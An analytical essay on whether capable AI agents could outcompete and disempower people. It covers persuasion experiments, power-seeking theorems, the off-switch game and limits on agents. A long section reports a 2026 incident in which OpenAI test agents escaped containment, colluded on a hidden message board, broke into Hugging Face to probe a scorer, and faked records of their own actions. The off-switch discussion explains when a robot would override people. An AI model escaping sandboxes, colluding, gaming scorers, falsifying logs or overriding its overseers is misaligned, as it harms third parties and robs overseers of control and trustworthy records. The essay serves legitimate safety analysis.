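The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because researchers tested AI directly against people with proven skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by a team mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

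The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
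| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also estimated scores for 275 individual persuaders from the first two experiments, and none beat the AI average.

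The AI systems had the lead because they wrote more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

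In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. The AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. They no longer found any effect on donations after about four and a half months. To keep people's support, an agent would probably have to keep talking to them, although nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

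Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and compared manipulating people to persuading a dog to give up a bone. The experiments weaken that comparison, at least for short written conversations with willing participants. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against one's interests.

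The results also fall well short of showing that AI beats organised groups. Each human persuader worked alone and could not paste in text, so a campaign office with a library of prepared answers might do better. The persuaders were strangers to their audience, whereas a politician or union leader may have built trust over decades. Persuasion is also only one part of benwr's second ability, which includes delegating work and holding coalitions together. A 14-minute chat doesn't test whether an AI can notice when somebody has done delegated work badly, or keep promises to people who want different things. Finally, a human campaign can easily copy the advantage by using the same AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this may give leverage to the companies that supply the systems, which could decide what positions their models will argue for.

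### Planning and acquiring resources

benwr's third ability has the weakest evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two working days. A working year is more than a hundred times as long. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear standard of success and no opponent, so even a much longer horizon would leave most of strategy untested.

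Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a small business. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices while paying a daily fee. The best model made more money on average than the human player, but only one person was tested. Every model also had runs in which its behavior broke down and never recovered, sometimes after it misread a delivery schedule. Averages hide these failures, but a company that collapses one time in ten will not last long enough to carry out a ten-year plan.

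Agents have done less well at running real shops. The refrigerator shop at Anthropic lost money in its first trial. Luna's shop relies on Andon Labs for its lease, credit card and legal status as an employer, which are among the hardest things for an agent to obtain by itself.

Prediction markets offer a more striking example of acquiring resources. The Hindustan Times article reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had increased a $100,000 portfolio on the market Kalshi by 6 per cent since June. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, a gain of more than 55,000-fold. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and any return ranked that high would be exceptional, whatever method produced it. People owned both accounts, and no account can keep growing as fast as the second did, because a bettor can win only what others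 are willing to bet.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers could turn Barak and Edelman's example of two firms into a real experiment. They would set up companies with equal money and legal powers, and put AI agents in charge of half of them and experienced human teams in charge of the rest. The human teams would need the best AI advisers available, or the test would measure the agents against an out-of-date opponent. The companies would have to compete for the same customers and staff, so that each side could respond to the other. Researchers would also have to record every time a person rescued an agent, because an agent that depends on rescue has not shown that it can manage alone.

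Luck plays a large part in business, so comparing a single pair of companies would show almost nothing. By the usual statistical rules, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in profits with 80 per cent probability takes about 64 companies in each group. The companies would also need to run for several years, and developers would replace the models several times in that period. Researchers could upgrade the agents during the study, but the result would then apply to a succession of models rather than to any one of them.

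The trial's rules would also be hard to set. An agent might do best by hacking a competitor or deceiving investors. Forbidding these tactics would protect real people, but the trial would then underestimate what the agent could do outside it. Researchers could simulate those parts of the trial with human players, though this would be less realistic.

A clear win for the agents would establish only the weaker version of step 1, that an agent can beat good human teams on equal terms. To threaten everyone, an agent would also have to turn that advantage into resources faster than its rivals could copy it, and before governments or other companies worked together to stop the agent.

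## Goals compatible with human interests

An agent that could outgrow every rival might still do people no harm if its goals were "compatible with human interests", the first of the two safety conditions in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. benwr doesn't define the phrase, and four quite different kinds of agent might meet the condition, at least for a while.

Suppose a very capable agent supplies a city with clean water. It may share the residents' values and care whether they are well. It may simply obey the water board. It may be indifferent to the residents but need the electricity that the city sells it. Or its aims may conflict with theirs, because it wants the water to cool its own computers and can't yet take it. The residents couldn't tell from the water which kind of agent they had, but each kind would stop supplying it under different conditions.

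People's values differ, so even an agent that shares human values, which looks like the safest kind, may share those of half the city and be in conflict with the other half. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists some of the unsolved problems: what to do about the preferences of evil people, how to treat people's wish to have more than their neighbours, and how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

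Obedient agents will carry out harmful orders, so the risk then depends on who gives the orders. If the chairman of a water board tells an obedient agent to cut off a district that voted against him, the district loses its water.

The indifferent agent's goals are compatible with human interests only while it needs something from the city. Once it can generate its own electricity, the same goals no longer protect anyone. Trade or property law might still protect people, as might the fact that sparing them takes few resources. Compatibility therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as its goals.

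An AI's goals can conflict with people's to different degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, meaning that it has goals people wouldn't want it to have. The dangerous cases are much more specific. An agent might give far too little weight to people losing their power, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs any harm to people. Thorstad calls the second problem "rapid swamping".

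Suppose the water agent values a healthy city at 100 and each new data centre at 1. It leaves the city alone if taking the water would let it build 50 data centres, but takes the water once it could build 500. Goals that are compatible with human interests in a weak agent can therefore be disastrous in a strong one, so good behaviour now is poor evidence of what a more capable agent with the same goals would do.

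### What the ants would want

Compatibility also assumes that someone can say what people's interests are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by those humans. They have to do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a human would consider good for ants.

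In the first scenario, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans can't help, because they have only ever done jobs that an ant could understand. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies.

In the next three memoirs, humans have learned about infectious disease, but they may only perform the old tasks, only pass on information, or only take actions an ant would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the colony. Their efforts do not save the colonies from a fungus. In the sixth, humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the safety of ants on one planet. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out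 what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. Allowing only actions that the ants have concepts for rules out much of the help the humans could give, but without that restriction, the ants can no longer tell whether the humans are helping them or farming anteaters.

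benwr's condition asks for less than Conitzer does, since it requires only that human interests survive. The fungus would have killed the ants anyway, so most of these humans are useless in the crisis but compatible. The anteater farmers clearly fail. The Council is the hardest case, because an ant that had a view about space travel would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what the ants want. If the Council gives up and simply maximises their pleasure, it is following its own idea of what is good for ants.

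Perhaps some things are right whatever anyone thinks, and a superintelligent system could discover them. Conitzer thinks this might make people more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks what they would say if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards. So a morally perfect agent could still fail benwr's test.

People, unlike ants, can ask for an explanation. Conitzer considers the reply that people could, with effort and help, always understand enough to contribute to decisions. He doubts this, partly because nobody has a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its invention. But an agent could cross benwr's threshold by being somewhat better at strategy than the best government or company, and people could probably follow many of its plans. The comparison with ants fits only agents far beyond that threshold.

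### From almost any goal to power

The usual reason to expect trouble from an agent whose goals aren't compatible with human interests is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Arguing from instrumental convergence to catastrophe requires at least four premises.

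1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom's list is survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
3. Intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things.
4. They will pursue them far enough to take power away from people permanently.

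In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It could calculate more digits with more computers, but people might switch it off or want the computers for themselves. Bostrom concludes that the agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, even though it isn't hostile to anyone.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds a premise about training. Even if agents tend to seek power, there is no danger if developers can remove the tendency and be confident before release that they have done so.

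Bostrom moves from premise 2 to premise 3 as if the first implied the second. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent that wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to invent new technology, since that would delay the delivery.

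The step from premise 3 to premise 4 needs even more argument. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. An argument for premise 4 has to show that an agent would care so little about its effect on people that it would accept their permanent loss of power in order to gain power itself.

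The items on Bostrom's list aren't equally well supported either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow, by contrast, finds a bias towards preserving them. A commenter discussing the 2025 paper replied that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as people do. Such an agent would want to protect its goals whether or not rationality requires it.

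### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to make the argument mathematical. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. An optimal policy is a way of moving that collects as much reward as possible. The paper then examines what optimal policies have in common when nobody knows which states carry the rewards.

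In a simplified version of their main example, an agent can let people shut it down, go into a room on the left, or go into one on the right. It can't come back. The diagram shows the states in which it can then stay for good.

```
start
 ├── shut down ───── off
 ├── left room ───── A
 └── right room ──── B or C
```

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and each state gets the top reward in 6 of them. An agent that cares about the long run should therefore accept shutdown in 6 cases, go left in 6 and go right in 12. Even without a wish to survive, it avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases because it can reach three of the four final states only if it keeps running.

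Turner and colleagues proved that in environments like this, at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three quarters for the small example, which matches the 18 out of 24.

The general theorem compares the futures available from two states. If the futures from one include a copy of the futures from the other once the states are relabelled, the first state gives at least as much power under most shufflings. Moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. Power here means the average ability to collect reward in the future:

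power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward in s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of being shut down is 1/2, the average of one random reward. The power of being in the right-hand room, where the agent can choose the better of two states, is 2/3.

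The theorem is about perfect policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the result to policies that real systems learn. They conjecture that agents that care a lot about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorems leave out

The agent in the example cares only about the final state, but a real agent might also care how it got there. An agent that loves calculating π might hate to stop for a week, even to capture more computers. Gallow allows for this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about her own actions. In any single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, so she has no general tendency to choose survival or resources.

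Gallow does find some biases. When Sia has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In a series of decisions, she tends to prefer early moves that give her more choices later. The first bias makes her less likely to seize power, because the results are unpredictable, while the second makes her more likely to, because it opens up many further plans. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

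This is a real blow to the claim that random agents will *probably* seek power, but it isn't very reassuring. As Tarsney says, a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. One of Gallow's own results is that, in a single choice among n options, Sia picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she has three options and one is to seize power, she takes it at least a quarter of the time. (With eleven options, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.1 per cent.)

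Thorstad questions the method of counting states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If the diagram above had ten sheep-counting states in place of "off", the best reward would be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever, and developers would have an easy way to keep them harmless. If instead a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting as one boring outcome, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

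Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the possible swaps would make him a criminal. Yet it isn't luck that he's not a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign values at random either. But the comparison doesn't settle whether training works as well on AI agents as a decent upbringing does on people, which is what the two sides disagree about.

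Having power in the theorem's sense also needn't hurt anyone, as Bales's example of a researcher who cures cancer shows. An agent could seek such power to save the whales. But Tarsney thinks that agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney still defends part of the argument. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position extends that range in every direction, an agent that maximises its expected utility (how good it finds each outcome, weighted by probability) will almost certainly choose it, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. Most real choices open some options and close others, so there is no general way to rank them by power.

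He proves this by comparing two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which hates one outcome and is happy with any of the others, is certain to avoid the bad outcome with the power to rule one out, but avoids it only five times in six with the power to raise chances. An agent that wants just one outcome gets it half the time with the power to raise chances, but only a third of the time with the power to rule one out. So it is impossible to say which power is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals.

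Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty, is an important exception. Tarsney shows that it appeals to almost every expected-utility maximiser, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to try. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power. It would predict most about strategically superhuman agents that are far enough ahead of everyone else.

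The argument still supports a conditional claim. If an agent's goals conflict with people's, it gives people little weight, and it has a good chance of gaining near-total power while giving up little, then it has a strong reason to take that power. The theorems don't show how likely anyone is to build such an agent, which depends on how agents get their goals.

### How training produces unintended goals

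Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behavior rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This training can go wrong even when everyone means well.

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block, so it learned to stand the red block on end.

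Sometimes the reward is correct, but the system learns to pursue something that only happened to accompany it in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The problem is hard to catch in advance because an agent that pursues keys and one that pursues open chests behave much the same during training.

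Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but denies that they will become catastrophic. He thinks that language models understand human morality too well to make crude mistakes, and that misgeneralisation should become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He tests this on an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

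That answer shows that the model could identify what people would want, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a laboratory and a deadline. Thorstad himself mentions that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them, so a deceptive system would also give a good answer.

Thorstad's examples of misgeneralisation date from 2022, and he is right that they involve very simple systems, but that makes them poor evidence for or against misgeneralisation in capable agents. The agents that broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them in 2026 were far more sophisticated. They could presumably have explained why breaking in is wrong, so moral knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. But a break-in during a test is a long way from a goal that would lead an agent to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's demand for evidence of misalignment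 on that scale still stands.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective. His alternative is an agent that knows it doesn't know the objective. In *Mohsen comments on Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a reply to benwr's post, Mohsen proposed this as a third safety condition, alongside compatible goals and enforced limits. It is probably a way to achieve compatible goals rather than a separate condition, because the agent still needs the right ultimate aim.

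Russell's three principles are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that it learns about them mainly from how people behave. He expects such a machine to ask permission and accept correction, because a person's objection gives it information about its objective.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which, and can switch the robot off, which is worth 0. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is

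0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits for the person's decision, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person has information the robot lacks. It therefore needs no separate rule telling it to obey.

Now suppose the person makes mistakes, and gives the wrong answer with probability e whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

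0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is 1/3. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot serves the person better by ignoring them.

The more the robot learns, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate from the judge. If q is the probability that the action is bad, waiting for a perfect judge has an expected payoff 20q higher than acting. Waiting for a judge who is wrong with probability e is better than acting only if e is below 2q/(1 + q).

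| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident should override anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. At that level of confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so the harm from a short delay could outweigh the benefit of asking. Russell carefully describes the robot's general incentive to let people switch it off as "non-negative", which means that it can be zero.

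The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong, since one whose confidence is justified will usually do what the person wants. If the robot starts by giving zero probability to the possibility that really is bad, no amount of evidence will make it consider that possibility, and it will have no reason to ask. Russell says a related guarantee, that the robot is worth having at all, depends on assumptions about its initial beliefs. Developers would have to get those beliefs right through training, with all the problems that training already has.

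Conitzer's ant example shows another limit. If humans asked the ants to approve an antifungal, the ants wouldn't understand the question, and their answer would be right half the time at best. With an error rate of 1/2 in the original example, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4. An agent that follows this reasoning defers to people only where they understand the choice well enough to improve on its own judgement, and otherwise acts as their guardian.

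### When faithful systems reduce people's choices

Even an agent that reliably does what people intend may leave them with less control over their lives. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this happens by design. People's intentions aren't fixed, and an AI system that talks to them all day helps to form those intentions. If its job is to satisfy what people want, the easiest way will often be to make them want something simpler, which it can do without any desire for power.

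Mitelut and colleagues argue that developers have to make preserving human agency a separate goal of the highest importance, because a system that is free to reshape people's intentions can also reshape their intention to stay free. They are answering the objection that people want to keep their freedom, so a system that took it away would not be following their intentions.

Whether Mitelut and colleagues are right depends on whether the system has to satisfy a person's earlier wishes or her later ones. Suppose a woman wants to learn to cook. Her assistant has a 60 per cent chance of teaching her, and a 95 per cent chance of talking her into being happy with ready meals. If the assistant is rewarded for her having what she wants at the end of the year, it does better by changing her mind. But if its reward depends on what she wanted in January, changing her mind doesn't increase its reward,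 and the argument fails.

But suppose that in June she decides for herself to take up running instead, and the assistant keeps nagging her about sauces. A sensible rule would respect her changes of mind except those the assistant caused, but that is very hard to apply when the assistant has been suggesting things to her every day for six months. The problem is therefore real, although it isn't an inevitable result of following people's intentions.

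Mitelut and colleagues have little evidence that this would happen in practice. They simulated truthful systems that recommended actions to people but never coerced them. The simulated people's goals could change drastically even when the system had only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence on them as other things did. The simulations show that the effect is possible in a simple model, but not how strong it is in real life.

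The closest real case is social media. According to Russell, algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to make people more predictable, which may be contributing to political extremism. This is evidence that software can change what people want. But because these algorithms are built around clicks rather than users' intentions, it isn't evidence that software faithful to those intentions will do the same.

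However, Russell cites work showing that a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still act to give the person more options, since any of them might turn out to matter. This protection probably weakens as the robot learns what the person wants. For example, a robot that is sure someone will only ever want ready meals has no reason to keep that person's kitchen.

A separate goal of preserving agency would give it such a reason. But somebody has to decide how much agency people have and which losses matter. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgements, because people can feel in control when they aren't. People would then be back in the position of wards whose guardian decides how much freedom is good for them. Letting people overrule the AI system's assessment would avoid this, but it would rely on human judgement, which Mitelut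 and colleagues think an AI system can manipulate.

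## Limits on what agents can do, and how they held in 2026

People who can't be sure of an agent's goals can still restrict what it is able to do. This is condition (b) in benwr's argument, and meeting it takes increasingly accurate judgements of what agents can do. Limits are attractive because they don't depend on the agent's goals. If a hospital lets an agent spend $5,000 a day, a badly behaved agent can waste at most that much each day, provided the limit holds.

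### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the hospital's agent orders medicines. The hospital and the agent's developer could limit it in several ways.

- **Ability:** The developer could supply a model that is bad at breaking into computers. This limit goes wherever the agent goes, but a model that writes software well will usually be fairly good at finding flaws in it too.
- **Access:** The agent could see the stock records but not the patient records or the open internet.
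- **Money:** The hospital could cap the agent's spending, as in the example above.
- **Authority:** A pharmacist could have to approve every order for opioids. This works only if suppliers turn down orders that lack an approval.
- **Running time:** The agent could shut down every evening and start again without its notes, which would make long schemes difficult.

A gap in one limit can undo another. An agent with internet access may find money its owner never gave it, and an agent without authority may talk the pharmacist into approving an order. The limits on single agents are also a poor guide to what a group could do. A hundred of these agents could together spend half a million dollars a day, and an agent about to shut down could pass its notes to one that had just started.

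### Judging the agent and stopping it in time

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. A sandbox only works if the agent can't escape it. Developers mostly learn how well an agent can escape by testing it, so they have to choose the limits for the test before they know the result. This choice gets harder when agents become too capable for the available tests to measure, as has happened with METR's time horizons.

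The number of agents matters as well. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of getting out, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, a single agent will almost certainly stay contained, but the probability that at least one of 20,000 agents escapes is about 86 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. If the first agent to escape can tell the others how it did so, they can all escape.

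Adding barriers helps. Three barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together only once in a million, provided their failures are unrelated. But if all three rely on the same software, one flaw may open them all.

Even a broken limit may do little harm if people can step in soon enough. That requires

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed on the first term, because he noticed the problem six months late. Each of the other terms can fail separately. An alarm is useless if the person who hears it decides nothing is wrong, or if the agent finishes before it can be stopped.

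### Why useful agents are hard to limit

A hospital agent that can't see the stock records, spend money or contact suppliers is safe, but it can't order medicine. Most of what makes an agent useful also makes it hard to limit, as with the delivery drivers kept to their planned route. Competition gives companies a further reason to loosen the limits.

The agents in OpenAI's research systems needed software packages for their tasks, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that could reach the internet. In its technical report on the events of 2026, OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and utility, based on how it understood the threat at the time. It had also trained one of its research models to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Persistence helps an agent finish long jobs, but it also keeps the agent trying when only forbidden methods are left.

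Some limits do little to reduce an agent's usefulness. One cause of the trouble at OpenAI was that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. An agent that can report that a task can't be done, without being penalized, is probably more useful than one that can't, because it gives its owner accurate information.

### From a missing file to a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that accompanied it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The last describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found during six days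 at OpenAI's offices.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package store, which became a message board | Nothing known |
| 26 May | Gained internet access | Around this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff followed up an alert, traced it to a hacking test and let the test go on |
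| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, regained internet access and found Hugging Face passwords and keys | Nothing known |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing known |
| 16–17 July | Went on attacking OpenAI's own systems | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
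| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI computer cluster | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

Agents began leaving files and notes when they had no proper way to finish their tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet, failed, and left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent, missing a different file, left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and started adding their own.

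The July break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way.

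OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them, at most 6 per cent, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one already available to the public.

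The agents divided up the work. One gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little running time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might teach the group something. Limiting each agent's running time therefore limited the group much less. The cooperation was far from perfect, and agents sometimes ignored each other's requests or got in each other's way.

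OpenAI describes the main motive as cheating by looking up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer. The scorer that OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

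### Damage, detection and containment

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The company found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. California's attorney general alleges that the repairs kept Hugging Face's security team busy for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). All this would almost certainly count as a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues use.

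OpenAI was slow to notice. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Willison highlights how the company learned the rest. OpenAI came across some stolen credentials, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and discovered that Hugging Face had already cancelled some while dealing with its own break-in.

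In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Even a company that owns all the computers may need more than a week to find everything it has running.

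However, OpenAI's response didn't end the attack on Hugging Face, which had subsided a week before the company knew that its agents were responsible. Limits on running time may have done more to end it than any person did. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents' runs had finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of every main coordinator they identified. The break-in had also revealed little of use about the scorer, so activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

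Shutting down an agent also doesn't undo what it has written, copied or taught to others. OpenAI's repairs in early July happened to erase the first message board, but agents built another within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

All of this evidence depends heavily on OpenAI. The company agreed the scope of the outside investigation with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They couldn't question the main model. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it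 misled them.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but subtle ones would have been harder to spot. This matters for any limit that depends on monitoring, because people can't step in on the basis of records that the agent can change.

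### Other incidents, and what the counts mean

There were other cases besides Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. One model had also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure by Anthropic in September.

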